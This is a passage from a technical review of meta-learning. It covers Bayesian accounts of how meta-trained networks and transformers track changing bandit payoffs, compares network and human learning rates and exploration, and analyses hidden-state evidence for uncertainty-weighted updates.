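This takes more memory. With two candidate rates, the agent needs three numbers (a belief for each rate and a weight). With a continuous range of rates, it needs a curve of probabilities, which a network with a finite number of units can only approximate.

### Why training should lead to this solution

The ideal agent needs to know the payoff probabilities and the possible hazard rates in advance. A meta-trained network is given neither, but there is a mathematical argument that it should learn to behave as if it had them. The argument is simplest for a network that only makes predictions and is trained to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

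Suppose each training sequence is produced by flipping one of two coins, picked at random. One comes up 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Among the sequences that begin with a 1, 80% come from the first coin, so the next flip is a 1 in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A network that learns this frequency gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, even though it was never told that there were two coins. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* calls such data "Bayes-filtered". If the coins swap between flips with probability 0.05, the frequency is 66.2%, so the network can also learn the effect of this hazard rate from the training data.

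Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, state the argument for changing sources. Let ψ(τ) be the probability that the training program draws task τ, and τ(x) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. The training sequences then follow the distribution

ξ(x) = Σ_τ ψ(τ) τ(x).

This is a Bayesian mixture, an average over the possible tasks weighted by their prior probabilities. If the network gives the sequence a probability of ρ(x), its expected excess log loss compared with the mixture is

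E_ξ[log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)] = D_KL(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two are identical, so the mixture is the only optimal predictor. To predict the next symbol, the mixture weights each task's prediction by the task's probability given the sequence so far, which is Bayesian updating.

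When the source changes, a "task" includes both the schedule of changes and the probabilities between them. Averaging over tasks then includes averaging over every time a change could have happened. The two-step update is a short way to do this for arms that swap at a constant hazard rate.

The formula identifies the best predictor but doesn't show how strongly training favours it. In the coin example, if a network ignores swaps and predicts 68% instead of 66.2%, its loss on that flip is only about 0.001 bits higher on average. The difference is larger when a swap follows a long run, so most of the training signal for learning the hazard rate comes from the flips after such swaps.

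Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for a trained network to match the mixture. Some setting of the weights has to produce the ideal predictions (realizability), and training has to find that setting (convergence).

Realizability requires memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor whose output doesn't depend on past observations can't in general match the mixture, however powerful it is otherwise, because the right weighting of the tasks depends on the history. Mikulik and colleagues tested networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps, and found that short windows greatly impaired performance. Extending the window to the full episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others it levelled off below that of the recurrent network.

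Researchers have also studied realizability for transformers, which can look back over the whole sequence at each step instead of carrying a hidden state forward. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that, for a regression problem whose rule changes at an unknown time, some transformer can approximate the Bayesian average over possible change times to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a transformer, and training can fail to converge, as it did on Duan and colleagues' bandit with 50 arms.

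### When the agent's choices decide what it sees

A predictor sees the same data whatever it predicts, but a bandit agent learns only about the arms it chooses. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* explains that the best policy isn't available at the start of training, so the agent has to generate its own data with its current policy. It therefore has to learn what past outcomes imply while improving the policy that produces them. If an early policy rarely tries an arm, the agent will have little data for learning what that arm's outcomes mean.

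The agent must also treat its own actions differently from its observations. If an expert who knows which arm is good chooses left, that choice is evidence that left is good. The agent's own choice of left is not such evidence, because the agent doesn't know which arm is good, so only the outcome should change its belief. The paper therefore treats past actions as interventions, which leave the probabilities of the tasks unchanged.

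What the network learns also depends on the training objective. Training it with log loss to predict what an expert would do on each task produces Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. With b = 0.75 in the swapping task, this agent would choose left on three trials out of four, for an expected reward of 0.575, whereas always choosing left would earn 0.65. The Bayes-optimal policy instead maximises expected reward but, according to the paper, is far harder to learn.

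Even this policy earns less than an oracle would, because it gives up some reward while finding out about the task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a racing driver who has to brake a few times to learn how slippery the track is.

When arms change independently, the agent also has to explore. Its belief about an arm it doesn't choose goes through only the second step, so it drifts back towards 0.5. If each arm changes with probability 0.1 per trial, an arm that was good with probability 0.1 will be good with probability 0.46 after ten trials in which the agent doesn't choose it.

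Reward also depends less on the accuracy of the belief than log loss does. When the two arms swap together, a belief of 0.6 leads to the same choice as a belief of 0.9. A network can therefore earn the maximum reward with poorly calibrated beliefs, as long as they are always on the correct side of 0.5. This means many different networks can be equally good at a bandit, whereas the KL argument singles out one best predictor.

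### Comparing trained networks with the ideal

Mikulik and colleagues tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. They trained ten networks for each task. For the prediction tasks, they gave each network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations, and summed the KL divergence between the two predictions over all steps. For the bandits, they compared total reward instead, because several policies can be optimal. The ten networks for each task behaved differently early in training, but all became nearly optimal.

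Mikulik and colleagues fed identical histories to both agents and trained two small networks to translate each agent's internal states into the other's. They then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much an agent's output changed when it continued from a translated state.

The second measurement is essential because a good match between states doesn't show that the network has learned to use the information. On the bandits, the states of untrained networks often matched the ideal states about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a flexible enough translator can recover almost anything from that state.

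None of their tasks changed within an episode. Genewein and colleagues removed this limitation for prediction. Their sources produced sequences of 256 ones and zeros, divided into segments. Each segment had its own probability of producing a 1, which the program drew afresh, and nothing marked where a segment ended. This is harder than the swapping arms, because the predictor has to notice each change and then estimate a new, unknown probability. The changes followed one of four patterns:

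- All segments have the same length.
- Segment lengths are random, with every length from 1 to 256 equally likely.
- The sequence splits at its midpoint with probability ½. If it does, each half splits at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on.
- The changes follow the prior of an exact method called LIN, which averages over every possible way to divide the sequence.

Partition tree weighting (PTW) is the exact predictor for the third pattern, in which the hazard rate depends on the time step. A change comes after step 128 with probability ½, but after any given odd-numbered step with probability 1/256. A network that matches PTW must have learned from the training sequences how the hazard rate varies over time.

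Genewein and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, each from ten random starting points, and tested them on 10,000 new sequences from the pattern they were trained on. On the LIN pattern, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. On the PTW pattern, the best run of each type came close to the optimum, although the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error and some types trained less reliably than others. When the segments had equal length, the networks learned the timing of the changes and did as well as a predictor that was given the timing.

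This is strong evidence that standard training can find near-optimal ways to track hidden changes, including some that took researchers considerable work to derive by hand. But the networks only made predictions, and Genewein and colleagues compared those predictions, not the networks' internal states, with the optimal predictor's. The match also holds only for the pattern of changes used in training and can weaken when the pattern differs.

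Kuo and colleagues combined hidden changes with reward in a restless bandit task. In the main version, each arm gives a reward with probability 0.1 or 0.9 and switches between the two with probability 0.1 per trial, independently of the other arm. The ideal belief state is two numbers, one for each arm. Kuo and colleagues computed the best policy by dividing the possible beliefs into a grid and calculating the long-run value of each choice at each grid point. Standard RL² agents came close to the optimal return over 300-trial episodes, and also did so when the arms had different payoffs or changed at different rates.

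The agents did this without forming the compact belief state. Training an agent to predict its next observation and reward brought its internal states closer to the ideal ones, but only in a narrow layer that took input from the recurrent units. The recurrent units still carried extra detail about the history.

The mismatch barely reduced reward on these bandits, but the standard agent fell short of the optimal return on a harder task. In this task, one door hides a tiger and another hides a treasure. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's gives −100, and listening for the tiger gives −1. In the hardest version, listening gives the correct side only 70% of the time, and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 per step. The belief is updated in the same two steps as in the swapping task, but being on the correct side of 0.5 isn't enough, because opening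 a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91% sure. Only the agent trained to predict came close to the optimal return. Good results on bandits therefore don't guarantee that training on reward alone will produce an accurate belief when a task requires one.

### How far the Bayesian reading goes

Recent studies have mostly tested the Bayesian interpretation on transformers that make predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that the gap between a transformer and the ideal predictor on a mixture of regression tasks almost disappeared after three or four examples. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured the gap on harder sources, some with a hidden structure that changed with every sequence. In one, each symbol stood for a pair of independent components, and the network had to infer which pair. After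 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor's excess loss was 0.038 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits.

The small transformers also looked Bayesian, but they were close to a Bayesian predictor that missed the structure of the task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds something similar for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Four Bayesian predictors describe the transformers' behaviour well across different training sets and stages of training. The predictors differ in their prior over tasks and in whether they use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. Calling a network Bayesian is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies the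 prior and the evidence it uses.

Researchers can also use the ideal predictor to forecast a network's mistakes. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that never changed, then changed both components of a source after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor for unchanging sources cannot represent such a change. After 1,024 symbols, the theoretical extra loss from the change was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This match supports the Bayesian interpretation more strongly than another good score on the training tasks would, because many predictors could do well on those tasks without failing in the same way elsewhere.

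Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that different beliefs can produce the same prediction. An observer who is certain that a coin is fair predicts a 1 with probability 0.5. So does an observer who thinks it equally likely that the coin's probability of a 1 is 0.2 or 0.8. If the next flip comes up 1, the first observer still predicts 0.5, but the second now predicts 0.68.

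Aswadi and colleagues worked out which belief a network's predictions imply. They let the network generate a long continuation of a sequence, treating each of its predictions as a real observation, and estimated the task from that continuation. Repeating this many times gave a distribution over tasks. For a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally likely, this distribution was close to the exact Bayesian one, both before any flips and after 32.

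They also found a departure from the KL argument. If training uses a fixed list of tasks, the mixture that minimises the loss gives probability only to tasks on that list. The transformers behaved this way when the list was short, but when it was long, they behaved more as if any task from the wider family were possible, although this isn't optimal for the training data. With lists of intermediate length, they first resembled the predictor for the whole family and later the one for the list, so the prior a network appears to have can depend on when training stops.

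Aswadi and colleagues tested a transformer trained on eight tasks on unfamiliar regression data, and the beliefs they recovered from it matched neither predictor. They could not tell whether the network's beliefs actually differed from both predictors or their method had stopped working, because the method relies on mathematical conditions that nobody has been able to verify for a trained transformer.

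## Experiments on bandits whose payoffs drift or jump

When payoffs change more often, a good learner should give more weight to recent outcomes. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do this. In 2016, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a meta-trained network with frozen weights.

### People learn faster when payoffs keep changing

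In the human experiment, 18 people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. One colour was correct on each trial, and the screen showed how many points each colour was worth if correct. The points varied at random, so participants only had to learn how likely each colour was to be correct. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct with probability 0.75. In the 170-trial volatile phase, the more likely colour was correct with probability 0.8, and which colour that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants began with the volatile phase.

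Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. The fitted learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. They also built a Bayesian learner that tracked the probability of blue, the volatility, and how quickly the volatility could change. When they fitted the delta rule to this learner's choices, the rates were within one standard error of the human averages.

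The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices slightly better than the delta rule, although its learning process had no parameters to fit. The difference was clearest on hard trials, where the expected payoffs of the two colours were less than 5 points apart. The Bayesian learner predicted 76% of these choices, compared with 69% for a delta rule with one learning rate per person and 73% for a delta rule with a separate rate for each phase. A version of the Bayesian learner that expected payoffs to drift and one that expected them to jump made different predictions on only 9 of 580 trials, according to Behrens and colleagues' supplement.

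*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* also reports that learning rates rise with volatility. The mean fitted learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. Not every human experiment finds this increase, but it is a clear prediction to test on a network.

### A frozen network in calm and volatile episodes

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on two arms with reward probabilities p and 1 − p. In some episodes p jumped often and in others rarely, and the agent could tell which only from its rewards. Episodes lasted 100 trials according to the task description, but 150 according to the list of training settings. As in the swapping task, the agent never has to explore, so the results show only how well it tracks the changes.

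With its weights frozen, the network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a delta rule. The delta rule used a learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed value on average across both kinds of episode.

None of these was a very strong baseline. UCB is designed for payoffs that stay the same. The Thompson sampling baseline assumed that payoffs drift in a Gaussian random walk (a series of small random steps) with the same volatility in every episode, but they jumped, and at two different rates. The delta rule had to use one learning rate in both calm and volatile episodes. Wang and colleagues did not compare the network with a Bayesian learner given a correct model of the task, so the result doesn't show how close the network came to the best possible performance.

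To find out whether the network adjusted its learning rate, they fitted simple models to its choices. They grouped the episodes into blocks of ten, each containing only calm or only volatile episodes, and fitted every block separately. The models combined a delta rule with a softmax, a formula that turns the estimated values of the arms into choice probabilities:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_left − V_right))).

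The inverse temperature β controls how consistently the agent picks the arm with the higher estimate. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always picks that arm. The models could also include a lapse rate ε, which allows for some choices independent of the estimated values.

All four models had a free β. They differed in whether α was also free or stayed at 0.5, and in whether ε was free or stayed at 0. A model with more free parameters always fits at least as well, so Wang and colleagues compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

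BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the agent's choices. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A block of ten 100-trial episodes contains 1,000 choices, so an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than about 3.5.

The models with a free α had the lower BIC, and the fitted α was higher in volatile blocks. Wang and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the choices of a delta-rule learner with α fixed at 0.5. Letting α vary gave no benefit, and the fits recovered the correct value in both kinds of block. This control shows that the fitting method does not simply produce higher learning rates whenever payoffs are volatile.

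The separate β also helps with interpretation, because the model could use a lower β to account for an agent that merely chose less consistently in volatile episodes. In people, *Affective bias as a rational response* found that volatility raised the fitted learning rate but had no significant effect on β.

### What a higher fitted rate leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that the network responds to outcomes differently in calm and volatile episodes, but weaker evidence that it estimates volatility and sets a learning rate accordingly. Adding the lapse rate improved the fit to the network's choices, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the network was not implementing exactly a delta rule. The fitted α may therefore summarise a process that has no learning rate.

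A two-step belief update with a fixed hazard rate never estimates volatility, but its effective learning rate still rises on average when the arms swap more often, because the agent's belief is then uncertain more of the time.

To see how large this effect can be, take an agent that always assumes h = 0.05 and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose that in every five trials, the first four outcomes favour the good arm and the fifth favours the bad one. In the calm version the arms never swap, and in the volatile version they swap every ten trials. After each outcome, the agent's belief gives a new expected reward for the left arm. The α that best matches these changes, by least squares, is as follows:

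| Outcomes used for the fit | Best-fitting α |
|---|---|
| Calm version | 0.13 |
| Volatile version, all trials | 0.19 |
| Volatile version, first five trials after a swap | 0.22 |
| Volatile version, next five trials | 0.14 |

The fitted learning rate is about 40% higher in the volatile version, although the agent follows the same rule in both. Wang and colleagues' control could not detect this, because a delta rule with a fixed α responds to every prediction error in the same proportion. The human experiment has the same limitation, since Behrens and colleagues did not include a Bayesian learner with a fixed hazard rate among the models they compared.

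Fitting α separately for early and late trials doesn't solve the problem. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* did this for rats over 2,630 blocks of trials and found higher learning rates in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten. This counts against a constant α, but the belief update with a fixed hazard rate has the same pattern (last two rows of the table).

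A better test would compare how the agent responds to identical recent outcomes after different earlier histories. Because the weights are frozen, an experimenter can feed the network any sequence of actions and rewards. One sequence would contain several swaps and the other none, but both would end with the same ten wins on the left. The sequences should be equally long, because Wang and colleagues' network also receives the trial number. After each sequence, the experimenter would feed the network misses on the left until it preferred the right arm.

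An agent with h fixed at 0.05 would switch after two misses in both cases, because ten wins in a row bring its belief to almost the same level whatever happened before. An agent that had inferred the hazard rate would switch after fewer misses when the history included swaps. If the network also switched sooner after that history, its hidden state would have to contain information about volatility as well as its belief about which arm is good.

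Another test would be to change the noise in the outcomes. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* explains that volatility calls for a higher learning rate, whereas random variation around a stable value calls for a lower one. Both produce surprising outcomes, so a learner that raises its learning rate after any surprise would do so in both cases. A learner that can tell them apart would lower its learning rate when only the noise increased.

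Either test would benefit from fitting a wider range of models, such as belief updates with fixed and inferred hazard rates, and delta rules that adjust their own α. *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms* (Ferguson, Fyshe and White, 2025) studies one such delta rule, IDBD, as a model of human choices. A rule of this kind could produce the same increase in fitted learning rates without computing the probability of a change.

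More recent work with recurrent networks supports the behavioural result. Tuzsus (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in dynamic environments*, reports that networks trained on a range of volatilities adjust both their learning rates and their exploration. *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* reports that networks predicting changing sequences have internal estimates of how precise their predictions are. This is closer to evidence of a mechanism, because it doesn't depend only on fitting a rule to the networks' outputs.

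### Networks and people on four drifting arms

Tuzsus and colleagues also studied exploration, using four arms whose payoffs drifted independently. Rewards ranged from 0 to 100 points, and an agent could learn about an arm only by choosing it.

They began by comparing 24 network designs, which covered every combination of these options:

- a simple recurrent network or an LSTM
- with or without computation noise, a random disturbance to the recurrent units that was larger when their activity changed more
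- actor-critic training or REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method
- no added incentive for varied choices during training, a constant incentive, or one that faded away

Each design trained for 50,000 episodes, by which point performance had stopped improving. The design with the lowest regret was an LSTM with computation noise, actor-critic training and no added incentive for varied choices. Tuzsus and colleagues compared 30 trained networks of this design with 31 men from the placebo group of an earlier drug study. Both groups completed 300 trials with the same payoff sequences.

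The networks and the people had similar regret. The data were 4.3 times as probable if the groups were equal as if they differed (a Bayes factor of 4.3), which is moderate evidence for no difference. But the networks switched arms much less often. The median network switched on 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for the median person.

Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models to find out why. The best ones used a Kalman filter, which plays the same role for drifting payoffs as the two-step belief update does for swapping arms. For each arm it tracks an estimated payoff μ and an uncertainty σ. After a reward, it moves the estimate for the chosen arm by a fraction κ of the prediction error:

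κ = σ² / (σ² + 4²),

where 4 is the standard deviation of the rewards around the arm's true mean. If σ is 4 points, the learning rate κ is 0.5, and if σ is 8 points, it is 0.8. The uncertainty falls when the agent chooses the arm and tends to grow again while it chooses others. The learning rate thus varies from trial to trial even though the filter assumes a constant amount of drift.

The full model then chose among the arms with a softmax over the scores

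μ + φσ + ρH.

H measures habit on a scale from 0 to 1, and rises towards 1 as the agent keeps choosing the same arm. ρ is the bonus for habit, in points. φ measures the effect of uncertainty. The agent tends to try arms it knows little about if φ is positive, which psychologists call directed exploration, and avoids them if φ is negative.

The median ρ was 16.6 for the networks and 9.7 for people. For the median network, choosing an arm many times in a row therefore raised that arm's score by up to 16.6 points above its estimated payoff. The median φ was −0.23 for the networks and 1.32 for people. An extra 5 points of uncertainty about an arm therefore raised its score by 6.6 points for the median person and lowered it by about 1 point for the median network.

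Habit is hard to separate from an aversion to uncertainty, because the arm an agent has just chosen is usually the one it knows most about. Tuzsus and colleagues checked their method by simulating agents with known parameters and fitting the model to the simulated choices. The fitted values of both φ and ρ correlated well with the true ones. But φ is still hard to interpret in this task, because agents tend to avoid bad arms, so the most uncertain arms are often the ones that used to give the smallest rewards.

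The sign of a repetition effect also needs careful interpretation. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulates learners on a drifting four-armed bandit, including some with a penalty for repeating the last choice. Learners with this penalty tend to switch arms, but the penalty does not depend on how uncertain each arm is. Frequent switching alone is therefore not evidence of directed exploration, and the comparison between networks and people depends on the fitted φ.

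Tuzsus and colleagues concluded that an agent can match human performance on this task without directed exploration. Their results support this for the networks they tested, which had 48 hidden units, but don't establish whether recurrent agents in general avoid uncertain arms. The researchers noted that networks with other designs or settings might behave differently.

### Larger networks explore more but still switch less

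A year later, some of the same researchers tested this in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025). They kept the design and the training procedure but varied the number of hidden units from 48 to 576, with 30 networks of each size. Directed exploration increased with network size. The mean φ was 0.80 in the largest networks and 1.48 in people, but the data were inconclusive about whether the two groups differed.

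The networks in the earlier study therefore avoided uncertain arms because they were small. A large enough network can learn directed exploration from reward alone. It could presumably track how long ago it tried each arm as well as the rewards each arm gave, but the fitted parameters do not show whether this explains the directed exploration.

The largest networks did not become more like people in every way. They switched on 12.9% of trials on average, even less than the smallest networks, while people switched on 29%. Their habit bonus was 15.9 points, compared with 10.9 for people. Mean regret over the 300 trials was 1,394 for the smallest networks, 1,209 for the largest and 1,390 for people, but the statistical evidence for any difference in regret was inconclusive. (Two of the largest networks had done so badly after their first training run that Flimm and colleagues trained them again.)

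More switching was associated with higher regret in both networks and people. Networks with more directed exploration (a higher φ) switched slightly less and had lower regret, so their switches were probably better chosen. People with a higher φ switched more, and those with the highest values did worse than those with moderate values.

Flimm and colleagues suggest that people might switch so often because they are curious, or because they are looking for a pattern that connects the arms. This task had no such pattern, but people couldn't be sure of that. The networks had a great advantage because they had already made 15 million choices on bandits with independent arms, over 50,000 training episodes of 300 trials each, although the payoffs in training had drifted faster. Looking for connections between the arms may be a sensible strategy for a wider range of tasks.

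People and networks differ in experience, so it is hard to treat the human switch rate as a standard that networks should reach. Flimm and colleagues propose testing whether people simplify their strategy with practice. If people switched less as they became familiar with the task, part of the gap in switch rates would come from what each group expected at the start.

The basic ability to learn within an episode may not require large networks with elaborate gates. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) trained simpler recurrent networks, compared them with LSTMs and gated recurrent units, and found that the simpler networks also learned to exploit the relationship between the two arms' payoffs. Networks this small could make it easier to identify the process behind a fitted learning rate, because they have fewer units whose activity needs explaining.

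## What happens in the hidden state when rewards change

An agent's choices can show that it learns faster in volatile episodes, but several internal processes could produce the same choices. The hidden state offers more direct evidence because an experimenter can record every unit on every trial, or alter the activity and observe the effect. Knowing what each process would look like in the recordings helps in interpreting them.

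### Three ways to give up an old estimate

In steady fading, as in the delta rule, all outcomes lose weight at the same rate over time, so the recurrent activity only has to hold the current estimate.

In uncertainty weighting, the activity also holds a measure of how precise the estimate is, and an outcome moves an imprecise estimate further. Suppose a learner's belief about an arm's reward probability has mean m and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the mean by s²/m and a miss lowers it by s²/(1 − m). The prediction errors are 1 − m and −m, so in both cases the effective learning rate is

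α = s² / (m(1 − m)).

If two beliefs have the same mean but one has twice the standard deviation, its learning rate is four times as high.

In detection and reset, the learner weights all outcomes equally until it has enough evidence of a change. It then discards its estimate and starts again. The recurrent activity must hold both the estimate and the evidence for a change, and some signal must trigger the reset.

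Suppose an arm has given 17 wins and one miss. If all reward probabilities were equally likely beforehand, its estimated reward probability is (17 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.9. The arm's true reward probability then drops, and it misses six times in a row. The table compares a delta rule with α = 0.2, a Bayesian learner, and a learner that starts again from an estimate of 0.5 after three misses in a row. The Bayesian learner assumes that before each trial the reward probability has a 1-in-75 chance of jumping to a new value anywhere between 0 and 1.

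| Misses since the reversal | Steady fading: estimate | Uncertainty weighting: estimate | Uncertainty weighting: standard deviation | Detection and reset: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

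With steady fading, the first miss changes the estimate most, and the activity would move along a single line in ever smaller steps. With uncertainty weighting, the first miss lowers the estimate by 0.07 and the third lowers it by 0.23. Meanwhile, the standard deviation more than triples and then falls, so a second component of the activity should rise and fall while the estimate is changing. With detection and reset, the estimate barely moves for two misses and then drops by 0.32 in a single step.

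These differences can disappear when researchers average over many sequences. By chance, a resetting learner resets earlier in some sequences than in others, so averaging over thousands of reversals turns the sudden jumps in its learning rate into a smooth rise and fall, much like the Bayesian learner's.

If an arm's reward probability can only be 0.8 or 0.2, then s² = (0.8 − m)(m − 0.2), so the estimate m determines the uncertainty s². In such a task, a network that tracked precision would hold no information beyond the estimate. When the reward probability can take any value, the same estimate can have different levels of uncertainty.

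### What a network needs to adjust its own learning rate

In a task of this kind, Foucault and Meyniel (2021, *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*) trained networks with 11 recurrent units to predict the next symbol in sequences of 380 ones and zeros. On each step, the probability of a 1 had a 1-in-75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1. The networks made no choices and received no reward. Their weights stayed frozen during testing.

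The full design was a network of gated recurrent units, and Foucault and Meyniel compared it with three reduced designs:

- Without gating, units could only add up their inputs. One unit's activity could no longer multiply the effect of another's.
- Without lateral connections, each recurrent unit received only the input and its own past activity.
- Without training of the recurrent weights, those weights kept their random starting values, and training adjusted only the connections to the output.

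They trained 20 networks of each design and scored them on a scale where 0% is the score for always predicting 0.5 and 100% is the score of the ideal Bayesian predictor. They also used a harder task with two hidden probabilities, one for the symbol that follows a 0 and one for the symbol that follows a 1. Each could jump independently of the other. The full design scored 99% on the simpler task and 98% on the harder one. Each removal lowered the score by this many percentage points:

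| Feature removed | One hidden probability | Two hidden probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Lateral connections | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Training of recurrent weights | 11.0 | 29.9 |

The formula for the learning rate suggests why gating, lateral connections and training all help. The size of an update is the learning rate times the prediction error, and gating lets a network multiply two changing quantities. Lateral connections let units that encode precision control the gates of units that encode the estimate. Training then has to tune the network to how often the probabilities change.

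On the simpler task, a delta rule with its learning rate fitted to the training sequences fell about ten times as far short of the ideal as the full design did. A more accurate fading rule, which keeps separate counts of ones and zeros and gradually shrinks them, fell about five times as far short. Steady fading therefore can't explain the full design's score.

Gating is not strictly necessary, but networks without it need far more units. An ungated network with 1,000 units reached 97.6%, and Foucault and Meyniel estimated from the trend across sizes that it would take more than 10,000 ungated units to match 11 gated ones. A gated network with three units came within 1% of the best score that larger gated networks achieved on this task.

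They also measured the effective learning rate on each step by dividing the change in the prediction by the prediction error. In the full design, it peaked shortly after each jump, at the same time as the ideal predictor's and almost as high. In the reduced designs, the peak was lower and came too early, and the learning rate was too high the rest of the time. But these curves are averages over 10,000 sequences with jumps on the same steps, so sudden resets could have produced them too. The recurrent activity provides stronger evidence for uncertainty weighting.

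### Reading precision and then changing it

Foucault and Meyniel defined precision as −log s, where s is the standard deviation of the ideal predictor's belief. They used linear regression to find the weighted sum of a network's unit activities that best matched this precision. On new sequences, the median correlation between the weighted sum and the ideal precision was 0.82. The lower the precision they read from a network, the larger the network's next update tended to be, with a median correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 for the ideal predictor.

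Precision is decodable from the recurrent activity, meaning that an experimenter who knows the correct values can fit a formula that recovers it. This does not show that the network uses precision, because the network may have no connections that perform the same calculation. Kuo and colleagues found the same reservoir effect as Mikulik and colleagues when they mapped the recurrent activity of untrained networks closely onto ideal beliefs about a fixed bandit.

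A decodable variable can also seem to have an effect that actually comes from another variable. The precision that Foucault and Meyniel decoded from their ungated networks depended heavily on the networks' prediction. The mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 5.2, compared with 0.7 in the full design and 0.6 in the ideal predictor. Precision in the ungated networks seemed related to the next learning rate only because both varied with the prediction.

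To find out whether the networks used precision, Foucault and Meyniel altered the activity directly. A network's prediction depends on w·h, the sum of its unit activities h weighted by the output connections w. The precision readout is another weighted sum, d·h. They added a disturbance q to the activity such that

w·q = 0 and d·q = δ.

The disturbance changed the precision readout by δ but left the current prediction the same. Its overall size was the same for every δ, so its size could not explain any difference. The network then received the next symbol. The prediction error was the same with and without the disturbance, so a different update meant a different learning rate.

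In networks with all three features, lowering the precision raised the next learning rate, and raising the precision lowered it. Removing any one feature eliminated the effect. This is strong evidence that the networks with all three features weight their updates by uncertainty.

Theory also predicts the size of the effect. If precision rises by δ, the standard deviation is multiplied by e^(−δ) and the learning rate in the formula above by e^(−2δ). An increase of 0.35 should therefore roughly halve the learning rate. A match with this curve would be more convincing than a change in the right direction alone, because many disturbances could make a network more or less responsive.

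An artificial disturbance can push the activity into patterns that never occur in normal operation. To avoid this, an experimenter could find two sequences that lead to the same prediction with different precision, and copy only the precision component from one to the other. The experimenter could also hold that component at its average value throughout a sequence. If the network depends on it, the peak in the learning rate after a jump should flatten. Removing gating before training can't show whether the original network depends on this component, because it produces a different network that may solve the task differently.

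### Agents trained on reward

A network trained on reward is under less pressure to represent precision than one trained on prediction, because a poorly calibrated belief can still lead to the right choice. A reward-trained agent may therefore not work like Foucault and Meyniel's networks.

Tuzsus and colleagues examined the hidden units of the reward-trained LSTMs that they had compared with people on a task with four arms whose rewards drifted. They first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activity varied most. Three directions accounted for 73% of the variance on average. Along these directions, activity formed a separate cluster for each arm the network chose. The clusters were far apart when the network's value output, its prediction of future reward, was high, and overlapped when it was low. Most switches to another arm happened where the clusters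 overlapped.

To combine results from different networks, Tuzsus and colleagues located two further directions in each, one that tracked the predicted value and one that tracked the odds of switching. Activity along the value direction correlated at 0.97 with the last reward and at −0.80 with activity along the switching direction. Activity after a poor reward therefore tends to reflect a less settled choice. This resembles a rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss, but they note that this rule alone would produce far more switches. They suggest that the networks combine something like it with a strong habit of repeating choices.

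Discounting old rewards at a steady rate and weighting rewards by uncertainty could both produce the correlation of 0.97, so it doesn't show how the networks combine old and new rewards. Payoffs drifted slowly and the networks usually stayed with one arm, so a running average of that arm's rewards would also be close to the latest reward.

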